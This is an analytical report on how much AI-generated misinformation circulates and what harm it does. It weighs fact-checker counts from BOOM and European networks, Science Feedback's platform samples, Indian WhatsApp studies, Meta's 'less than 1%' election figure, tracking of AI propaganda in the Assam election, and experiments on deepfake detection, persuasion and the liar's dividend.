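Outlook India's *Manufacturing Reality* correctly reports that 219 of the 1,067 items BOOM debunked in 2025 (20.5%) were AI-generated, but it overstates BOOM's findings on the Bihar election. It describes all 77 of BOOM's fact-checks on the election as involving deepfakes and AI-generated political content, whereas BOOM counted nine deepfakes of political leaders among them.

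### A sample from six platforms in Europe

Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) comes closest to measuring views. Science Feedback, a non-profit fact-checking organisation, worked with fact-checkers in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The team asked six large platforms for random samples of posts, but only LinkedIn provided one, so the team had to search the others by keyword.

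It used about 100 keywords per language on health, climate change, migration, national politics and the war in Ukraine. Half were neutral words, such as "migrants", and the rest were ambiguous or typical of false claims, such as "climate scam". The resulting 3.3 million posts, mostly from October 2025, had about 18 billion views. The team used a language model to filter out irrelevant posts, then drew 500 posts per platform and country for fact-checkers to code.

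The draw favoured posts that many people had seen. A video with a million views was 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 10,000. If post *i* has $v_i$ views and *A* is the set of AI-made posts, the expected share of AI-made posts in such a sample is approximately

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in A} v_i}{\sum_{i} v_i}$$

Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* describes "one in four" misinformation posts on TikTok as containing AI-generated content, but the figure is an estimate of the share of misinformation views that went to such posts. The share of posts could be much higher or lower.

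One fact-checker coded every post from a country, and a second independently coded a fifth of them. They agreed 85% of the time. They also judged whether each post they classed as misinformation contained AI-made images or video, but didn't try to identify AI-written text.

The last column below multiplies the two published figures to estimate how often people on each platform saw AI-made misinformation when they viewed posts on these subjects.

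| Platform | Misinformation as a share of posts, weighted by views | AI-made share of misinformation | AI-made misinformation as a share of posts, weighted by views (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% | 24% | 6.0% |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 19% | 2.3% |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 7% | 1.0% |
| X | 10.6% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |

The platforms differ partly because TikTok and YouTube carry only video, while the others also carry text, in which the coders could not recognise AI. The figures in the lower rows are also rough. Instagram's 2.6%, for example, represents at most about four posts.

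These percentages don't apply to everything people see on the platforms. The keywords favoured subjects that attract false claims, such as health and migration, which probably raised the misinformation figures. The calculation also leaves out abusive posts and "borderline" ones, which support a misleading story without making a false claim. The sample excluded entertainment too, so it would have missed most of what BOOM calls AI slop, such as a picture of Lionel Messi at the Kumbh.

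Of the AI-made misinformation that entered, 57% on TikTok and 61% on YouTube was about health. Every video on one YouTube channel featured "Dr. Isabela Navarro", an AI-generated woman in a white coat with fake diplomas behind her. In a video with 61,700 views, she said that honey can raise testosterone levels, for which there is no solid evidence in humans. The channel earned money from YouTube.

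Only 16.5% of the AI-made misinformation in the sample had a visible label. Science Feedback gives rates of 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube, and found no labels elsewhere. These can't be the rates within each platform, because the overall rate would then be no higher than 14%. All four figures would fit a total of 109 AI-made items, of which 15 had labels on TikTok, two on Facebook and one on YouTube. If so, TikTok's own rate was higher than 14%. TikTok puts its label on the video itself, while YouTube puts its notice in the description, where viewers can easily miss it.

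AI-made content's share has probably grown rapidly, as Science Feedback infers from its figures, but its two waves can't show how fast because the first, in spring 2025, didn't measure AI-made content.

The October sample allows a rough check on European fact-checkers. That month, 12.2% of the EDMO network's fact-checks were about AI-generated content. The simple average of the AI-made share of misinformation on the six platforms was 9.5%, and giving more weight to TikTok and YouTube would raise it. The two measures cover different countries and subjects, but they give little reason to think that European fact-checkers greatly exaggerated AI's role.

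The European results apply less well to BOOM's finding. TikTok had the highest AI-made share in Europe, but India banned it in 2020. The closest substitutes for short videos in India are Instagram and YouTube, where the European shares were very different.

### Posts that users flagged on X

Volunteers on X write Community Notes to correct misleading posts. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) collected more than 150,000 pairs of notes and posts with images or video, and classified the posts as miscaptioned, edited or AI-generated. The AI-generated posts spread disproportionately, mainly through likes, while miscaptioned posts drew more discussion, such as replies. So AI-generated posts probably made up a larger share of the engagement with flagged posts than of the flagged posts themselves, the opposite of the made-up example above.

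Volunteers were initially slower to report AI-generated posts, but they agreed more readily once someone had identified one. When a correction is slow, people can see a post many times before any note appears.

Like BOOM's count, this collection depends on what somebody chose to correct, and it also depends on what the volunteers wrote. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025), an earlier study of X, used a language model to identify AI-generated posts from their notes. If a volunteer mistook an AI-made explosion for old footage, this method would probably misclassify the post. Researchers can therefore use notes to help compare the reach of known AI fakes with that of other flagged posts, but not to count the AI fakes that nobody noticed.

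### WhatsApp groups in India

BOOM, an Indian fact-checking organization, found that 20.5% of the content it debunked in 2025 was AI-generated. That figure doesn't measure how much AI-made misinformation people see. Public posts are only part of what Indians see, and private messages are hard to study. WhatsApp has more than 600 million users in India, and its encryption prevents outsiders from reading their messages. Kiran Garimella, a researcher at Rutgers University, and Simon Chauchard, who studies Indian politics, developed a tool that lets people donate messages from their groups to researchers.

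Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse* used WhatsApp data donated by about 400 people in rural northern India, who belonged to more than 1,000 groups that had shared over a million pieces of content. It examined about 2,000 items that WhatsApp had marked "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023. The app adds this mark after a message has passed through a chain of at least five chats.

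Fewer than a dozen of the items, or less than 0.6%, were recognisably AI-made. Some were deceptive, such as images of a futuristic building presented as the new railway station in Ayodhya. Others included a video of a muscular monk making hateful remarks about Muslims, an inspirational clip and a meme about Gandhi. Garimella found no AI-written text, perhaps because the tools were still poor at Hindi or because such text is hard to recognise.

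These donors were volunteers, not a random sample of Indians or even of villagers. Garimella argues that any item that spread widely enough would probably have appeared in their groups. That argument is fair for content that went viral across the region, but weaker for a fake that circulated mostly in cities or in another language. The result is also a share of viral items rather than views, so a video that reached ten million people counts the same as one that reached a few thousand.

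Estimating how much of Garimella's sample was misinformation allows a rough comparison with BOOM's 20.5%. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (2024) classed 26% of the viral content it sampled in India as misinformation. At that rate, about 520 of Garimella's 2,000 items would have been misinformation. Even if all the AI-made items were misleading, they would have made up only about 2% of that misinformation.

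In 2023, by contrast, 8.2% of BOOM's fact-checks were about AI-generated content. If the WhatsApp figure were typical of false content in India, BOOM would have been about four times as likely to check an AI-made item as another false one. But BOOM finds many of its claims in public posts on X and Facebook, where AI fakes may have been more common than in village WhatsApp groups, so part of the gap could reflect a real difference in what people saw on each platform.

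Interaksyon's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* quotes a similar estimate from Garimella during the 2024 national election: "Maybe 1% of the content we have seen is AI-generated". His wording suggests an impression from work in progress, not a final count.

Both figures predate the video generators of 2025 and the second half of that year, when the AI-generated share of the content BOOM debunked rose to 29%, compared with 20.5% for the whole year. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (2025) uses a much larger Indian collection, with 5.16 million messages from 5,953 groups, but it examines how harmful messages spread rather than how many were made with AI. Nobody appears to have published a comparable AI share for Indian WhatsApp in 2025 or 2026, so it is impossible to tell whether AI-made content there has grown from 1% to 3% or to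 20%.

Phone calls are even harder to observe. In the two months before the 2024 election, Indian voters received more than 50 million AI-generated calls in the cloned voices of political leaders, according to Outlook India. Parties used such calls to campaign, so many were probably not misinformation. But the calls show that people can encounter a lot of AI-made political content that never appears in a sample of posts or a fact-checker's database.

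### Meta's "less than 1%"

Meta also reported a low figure for 2024. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024) that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up "less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation" during the periods of the European Parliament election and major elections in ten countries, including India.

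Of BOOM's 307 fact-checks on India's national election that year, 12 were AI-related, or 3.9%. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Meta's figure, because Meta counted AI content only on certain subjects but divided by a total that covered all subjects. For example, an AI-made advert for a diabetes cure would be missing from the AI count, while every false health claim would still be in the total.

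BOOM's figures for May 2024, at the height of the election campaign, show how much this matters.

| Calculation for May 2024 | Result |
|---|---|
| All AI items ÷ all fact-checks (13 ÷ 128) | 10.2% |
| AI items on the election ÷ fact-checks on the election (3 ÷ 101) | 3.0% |
| AI items on the election ÷ all fact-checks (3 ÷ 128) | 2.3% |

Meta's calculation resembles the last row, although "politics and social topics" is broader than one election. BOOM's 12 election items were 0.9% of its 1,291 fact-checks for all of 2024, which is under 1%, like Meta's figure. The comparison isn't exact because Meta counted only election periods, but it shows that a newsroom can have an AI share of 8.4% and still produce a figure like Meta's.

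The remaining difference could have several causes. Meta pooled India with places where AI fakes may have been rarer, and it left out X, where BOOM finds many of its claims. Clegg also refers to "ratings" without explaining whether a fact-check applied to 50 copies of a video counts once or 50 times. If copies count separately, an old video that keeps resurfacing would add far more to the total than a new deepfake that few people shared.

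Clegg presented the figure as evidence that fears about AI in elections "did not materialize in a significant way". Meta had an interest in that conclusion because it runs the platforms and makes AI image generators. It also published no counts that outsiders could check. More importantly, the figure is still a share of debunked content. It may include some of BOOM's 12 items, since BOOM was one of Meta's partners.

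### Tracking AI posts in the Assam election

The Dutch foundation DAHRD searched Facebook, Instagram and X for political propaganda in Assam, which elected a new state assembly on 9 April 2026. Its analysts examined 2,462 posts from November 2025 to early April 2026, according to The Observer Post. Scroll's *Ahead of Assam polls, AI-generated disinformation targeted Muslims, state Congress chief* reports that they rated 432 Facebook and Instagram posts as "likely" or "very likely" to be AI-generated.

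BOOM's *The Reel Election* (2026) gives the fullest account of the findings. DAHRD described a network of 273 accounts, ranging from pages linked to the BJP and to Assam's chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma, to anonymous accounts that mass-produced AI videos. The same videos often appeared on several accounts within hours. Some falsely showed the opposition leader Gaurav Gogoi singing Pakistan's national anthem. Others portrayed Bengali-speaking Muslims as "infiltrators" or used AI-generated young women to mix Assamese pride with political messages.

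The 432 posts had 45.4 million views, but the attention was very uneven. One Instagram account, Politooons, received 40.2 million of those views.

| Source of AI posts | Posts | Views | Average views per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politooons | 102 | 40.2 million | about 394,000 |
| All other accounts | 330 | 5.2 million | about 16,000 |

Politooons published 24% of the AI posts and received 88% of the views. If DAHRD had missed that account, its total would have been 5.2 million views, and the campaign would have looked far less important. An earlier DAHRD count, covering three months before the election, also shows how much totals depend on what researchers track. It included just over 150 AI-generated posts among 8,635, with nearly 1.4 million views, according to The Quint. AI posts made up less than 2% of that collection but about 18% of the later one. Because the two collections overlap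 in time, the difference is more likely to come from the choice of accounts and posts than from a sudden surge in AI propaganda.

Some of DAHRD's larger numbers are unreliable as measures of audience. It put the combined reach of the 273 accounts at more than 400 million, over 16 times the number of registered voters in Assam. That sum counts people once for each account they follow, and includes people outside Assam. DAHRD then calculated that a single AI post would reach four million people at an engagement rate of 1%. That would require every account to share the post, with no overlap between their audiences. Even Politooons averaged only a tenth as many views, and some of those would be repeat views.

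The figures for likes are also inconsistent. BOOM reports more than 100,000 likes for all 432 posts but 4.57 million for Politooons alone. The view counts are consistent across the published accounts.

Not all of the 45 million views were of misinformation, either. A video of an AI-generated woman praising Assamese culture may be propaganda without making a false claim. A fact-checker would then have nothing to debunk, and coders using Science Feedback's rules might class the video as opinion.

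Tracking shows things that a random sample would probably miss. DAHRD could identify who posted the videos, follow them from one account to another and record 31 deepfakes of Gogoi. It could also document posts before they vanished. Rizwan reports that the BJP posted an AI-generated video of Sarma shooting at images of two Muslim men and later deleted it. Science Feedback's coders, by contrast, excluded from their sample any post that had disappeared before they reached it.

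Random samples are especially poor at finding a local campaign. If a campaign receives one in every 10,000 views on a platform, the chance that a view-weighted sample of 2,000 posts contains none of it is about

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{2000} \approx 82\%$$

The sample would still give a reasonably good estimate of the platform's overall AI share, because such a small campaign hardly changes that share. But the campaign could be a large part of what voters in one state see.

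DAHRD's tracking didn't measure how many views all posts about the Assam election received, so 45 million views could be a large or small share of the total. A view-weighted sample of election posts in Assamese, Bengali and Hindi would show which.

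## Whether AI-made fakes are believed and change minds

A view count shows only that a post appeared on somebody's screen. Chowdhury's description of synthetic media as "a primary instrument of influence" also implies that viewers believed the fakes and then thought or acted differently. Researchers can test both in experiments, but they have run few in India, and few anywhere with the kind of material BOOM debunks.

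### Telling AI-made media from real

Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked people on a website to sort 20 images into real photographs and AI-generated ones. The 165 participants completed 233 sessions and were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Pavão chose hard cases from the image generator Midjourney. Some of the pictures BOOM debunked were much easier to identify because they still carried a chatbot's watermark.

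*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested videos of a single person speaking, for instance at a podium or in a studio. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched five-second clips without sound. Half the clips were fake, though the volunteers didn't know that. They recognised 52.6% of the newest AI videos as fake and 76.0% of the matching real videos as real.

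Viewers called 52.6% of the AI videos fake, more than twice the 24% of real videos they called fake. Shykula and colleagues describe 52.6% as barely above chance, but that understates how well the viewers did, because viewers who saw no difference would have called about 24% of the AI videos fake too. The result varied a great deal by generator. Viewers caught 76.5% of the videos from Grok Imagine but only 25.2% of those that LTX 2.3, an open-source model, had built from the first frame of a real video. That is close to the rate at which they called real videos fake, so they couldn't tell these videos from real ones.

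People did better in two other experiments. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) judged 76% of videos correctly. They were as confident about deepfakes as about real videos, though they misjudged deepfakes more often. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people judged whether the speaker in each video was really the person named, and they were right 81% of the time.

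| Experiment | Material | Fakes recognised | Real items recognised | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavão | Images | not given | not given | 54% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Silent videos of people speaking | 52.6% | 76.0% | 64% (calculated) |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Real and deepfake videos | 72% | 79% | 76% |
| *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* | Videos of named people | 73% | 88% | 81% |

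The last experiment is most similar to BOOM's deepfakes of generals and ministers, because viewers had a particular person in mind, but 24 people is a tiny sample. Silent clips are a poor test for those deepfakes, because many of them added a cloned voice to real footage.

In all four experiments, people knew to look for fakes. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) identifies this as a typical limitation of such research. Someone scrolling through WhatsApp isn't marking videos as real or fake and may be easier to fool, but they can also see who sent the video and what other people say about it.

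Such clues, and the viewer's politics, can matter more than the recording. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on a March 2024 tweet with an AI-generated recording of Sudan's army chief, General al-Burhan. Only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI. Commenters generally distrusted the recording, mostly because the tweet's story clashed with their political views. Others believed the recording but still rejected the story. If Indians and Pakistanis judge the same way, a video of an Indian commander admitting defeat will mostly convince people who already thought India had lost.

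### AI fakes compared with edited video and text

AI adds little danger if a fake made without it would have fooled the same people. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) describes two randomised experiments in which viewers found professionally produced deepfakes about as credible as other fake media. General political and digital literacy protected people better than short warnings did.

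In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) tested deepfakes, conventionally edited videos and written claims in an experiment with 2,085 participants. The fakes suggested that their target was involved in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. Fake videos substantially damaged the target's reputation, while text-only fakes did not, and journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage.

The two results suggest that using video instead of text matters more than using AI instead of editing software. AI therefore adds most when a propagandist would otherwise use a forged letter or an invented quotation, as with the faked admissions by Indian commanders. It adds much less when the propagandist could reuse real footage, such as a video of a burning airport. This is an inference, because researchers seem not to have directly compared AI fakes with recycled footage, which is the material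 BOOM debunks most.

AI-written text may be more of a problem than Dan's result implies. A 2026 report by the International Panel on the Information Environment drew on 24 randomised trials with more than 33,000 participants. According to EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub*, the report concluded that people often find false AI-generated text more credible than true information, but are getting better at spotting fake images. This is compatible with Dan's result, since a reader may find an article credible without thinking any worse of a politician. If text is the larger danger, BOOM's count largely misses it, since the 108 AI items from 2024 were all voice clones, images or deepfakes.

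Telling people that something is AI-made doesn't fully undo its effect. In two experiments with 1,223 participants, *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* found that a misleading AI-written article influenced readers' reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. Warning readers beforehand lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence. Debunking the content worked better, and only combining the warning with the debunking eliminated the influence entirely.

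*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 participants that used a deepfake of a supposed witness. A warning raised ratings of how fake the video looked by about 0.9 standard deviations, but lowered ratings of its reliability by only about 0.5 (converted from partial eta-squared values of 0.179 and 0.062). Many viewers therefore seem to have accepted that the video was probably fake without discounting its content as much. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* describes the same problem with fake confessions. India's labelling rules could have this problem too, even if platforms start to apply them.

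### The argument that the fears are overblown

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that generative AI would have modest effects on misinformation at best. They addressed fears that AI would increase the amount of misinformation, improve its quality, and tailor it to each person.

They argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. Misinformation was already plentiful and easy to produce before generative AI, yet the average internet user consumed very little of it. Most of it was consumed by a small group of very active users, who were distinguished by low trust in institutions or strong partisanship rather than better access. Because people's attention is also limited, additional misinformation should mostly replace older falsehoods.

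In the counts from BOOM and the European fact-checkers, AI items rose while other debunks fell. AI fakes may be replacing other fakes, but a newsroom that can only write three articles a day would have to write fewer other debunks to cover more AI items, even if the supply of other fakes hadn't fallen.

The demand argument also fits slop badly, because people can watch an AI-made video of a tiger attacking a man in Maharashtra without distrusting institutions or looking for falsehoods. Slop's makers design it for the algorithms that choose what people see next, so it competes with cricket clips and film trailers as much as with other misinformation. People's limited attention still restricts its spread, but it doesn't need viewers who want to be misled.

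Simon and colleagues pointed out that people had long been able to make convincing fake pictures with Photoshop. Barari and colleagues' experiments and the dominance of recycled footage during the May 2025 war support this argument, though the faked confession is the main exception.

They also argued that reliable news would benefit from AI. Suppose people consume an amount *R* of reliable content and a much smaller amount *M* of misleading content. If AI increases the first by a fraction *r* and the second by a fraction *m*, misinformation gains more in absolute terms only when

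$$M m > R r, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \frac{m}{r} > \frac{R}{M}$$

Simon and colleagues put the required ratio between 20 and 100, because misleading content is rare. It could be far lower in India. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* classed 26% of its Indian sample as misinformation, which would make *R/M* about 2.8. The real ratio is probably higher, because viral messages are only part of what Indians read and watch, but it may still be well below 20.

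Simon and colleagues were also reassured that most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets. That is less reassuring in India, where several television channels reported an invasion of Pakistan that never happened. The researchers acknowledged that their evidence came mostly from wealthy democracies and that they could not rule out greater harm elsewhere.

On personalisation, they argued that reaching people costs more than making content for them, and that political advertising has small effects because persuasion is difficult. More recently, however, the International Panel on the Information Environment found that chatbots appear more persuasive than the static text used in most trials. That matters for AI and politics generally, but BOOM's items are viral posts, and everyone who saw a given post saw the same thing.

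Dan's experiment is a more relevant challenge, since the fake videos did change what participants thought of the people targeted. But participants in experiments watch what researchers show them, while someone on a phone might scroll past a fake video or see a denial soon after.

*Preaching to the converted*, based on a survey experiment in India, suggests that misinformation could persuade more people if it invokes an identity shared across parties. If voters instead process it along party lines, it appeals only to people who already support the politician behind it. By that reasoning, the deepfake in which General Dwivedi planned to cut the number of non-Hindu soldiers could have persuaded more people than Manoj Bajpayee's fake endorsement of the RJD.

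Simon and Altay later repeated in *Generative AI and elections* that the concerns were overblown "in light of the available evidence". That conclusion depends heavily on how one interprets the gaps in the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says evidence on later stages, such as impact, is scarce because there has been too little research, not because such campaigns have been shown to fail. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that AI fakes are harmless, but it does not support the word "primary".

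### Real footage dismissed as fake

AI fakes can also do harm when nobody believes them. Once people know that convincing deepfakes exist, someone caught on camera can claim that the real recording is fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron called this the "liar's dividend", as *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) explains. In court, the claim can help a defendant even if it doesn't persuade the judges.

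*The First AI War*, by Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking organisation based in Canada, describes how people called real images fake during the war between Israel and Iran. When explosions hit Tehran on 13 June 2025, Factnameh's staff expected the usual old pictures but found none, because residents were posting so much real footage. Instead, some people claimed that a photograph of a corpse in the rubble in Tehran came from Syria. Many later dismissed an authentic video of a rocket striking a busy Tehran street as AI-generated propaganda for the regime.

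Only the second of these cases depends on AI. People who said the corpse was in Syria were accusing others of recycling footage, an accusation they could have made 20 years ago. Simon and colleagues made a similar point about the liar's dividend, noting that Donald Trump had questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape long before the current tools existed. Factnameh also gives no count of such dismissals, so its account can't show whether they have become more common.

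In January 2026, Yogi Adityanath, the chief minister of the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, dismissed images of a demolition near Manikarnika Ghat in Varanasi as "fake" after opposition leaders shared a collage of five. BOOM's journalists confirmed in *The Year AI Disinformation Scaled* that at least two were authentic and that a Hindu shrine had stood at the site. They used old Street View images and YouTube videos to find the spot, and a local reporter checked it in person. Several of the other images were old or unrelated, which made it easier to dismiss the whole collage.

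In the experiments reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found that warning people about deepfakes can make them distrust real political videos. Barari and colleagues found that partisan bias affected people's judgments of authentic videos more than their judgments of fabricated ones. The chief minister's supporters and opponents might therefore disagree more about a real demolition video than about a fake one.

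The error rates in Shykula and colleagues' experiment show how general suspicion could lead people to doubt many real videos. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 videos a person sees are AI-made, and that the person judges them as the volunteers did. They would suspect 26 of the 50 fakes (52.6%) and 228 of the 950 real videos (24%), so about nine in ten of their suspicions would be wrong. Half the clips the volunteers saw were fake, and people would probably be less suspicious if they rarely saw one. But people who constantly hear that AI is everywhere may remain too suspicious.

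Surveys measure this loss of trust only loosely. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reports a British YouGov poll for Full Fact in which just 3% of people said it was very easy to tell whether an online video is genuine or AI-generated. In the same poll, 48% said political misinformation had affected their trust in institutions such as the government and parliament. That question covered all kinds of political misinformation, not just AI-made fakes, and people don't always know why they trust a government less.

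British answers are also no substitute for Indian ones. Ahmed, Wang and Bee (2023) ran a survey experiment in India for *Adjusting news accuracy perceptions after deepfakes exposure* because little research had examined whether deepfakes cause scepticism about news in societies with low digital literacy.

### Harm from slop and from deepfakes of officials

Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (October 2026) raised the question of how many of the AI fakes that the charity checks actually cause harm. *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study Full Fact produced with the University of Westminster, gives a partial answer. It applied a risk model to 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items that circulated in Britain between January 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 46 (41.1%) had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific consequences, such as unrest, financial loss or damage to health,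 while the other 66 had little or no such potential.

These are judgements about potential harm, and the study did not trace how the items affected the people who saw them. The 112 were also not a random sample. If the same share applied to BOOM's 219 AI items, about 90 would be potentially harmful, or 8% of everything BOOM debunked in 2025. The real number could be well above or below that, because BOOM's mix of subjects is different.

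Most of the 78 slop items were probably harmless. It matters little, for example, whether someone believes that Lionel Messi went to the Kumbh. But slop can cause trouble without changing anyone's opinions, even if people believe it only for an evening. BOOM reported that the leopard pictures kept Lucknow's forest teams up all night, and that the boy who made them ended up in a police van.

The 45 deepfakes of prominent Indians are better described as "influence", since their makers seem to have wanted to change people's minds. They also used the format that did damage in Dan's experiment. But nobody appears to have measured what Indian viewers believed after watching them. Pakistani accounts spread many of the clips, and viewers in Pakistan who enjoyed hearing an Indian admiral blame his government may already have agreed with the message.

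The most direct harm may come from items in neither group, such as an AI clone of Nirmala Sitharaman promoting a fake investment platform. Someone who believes the clone and sends money has been influenced, and the loss can be measured.
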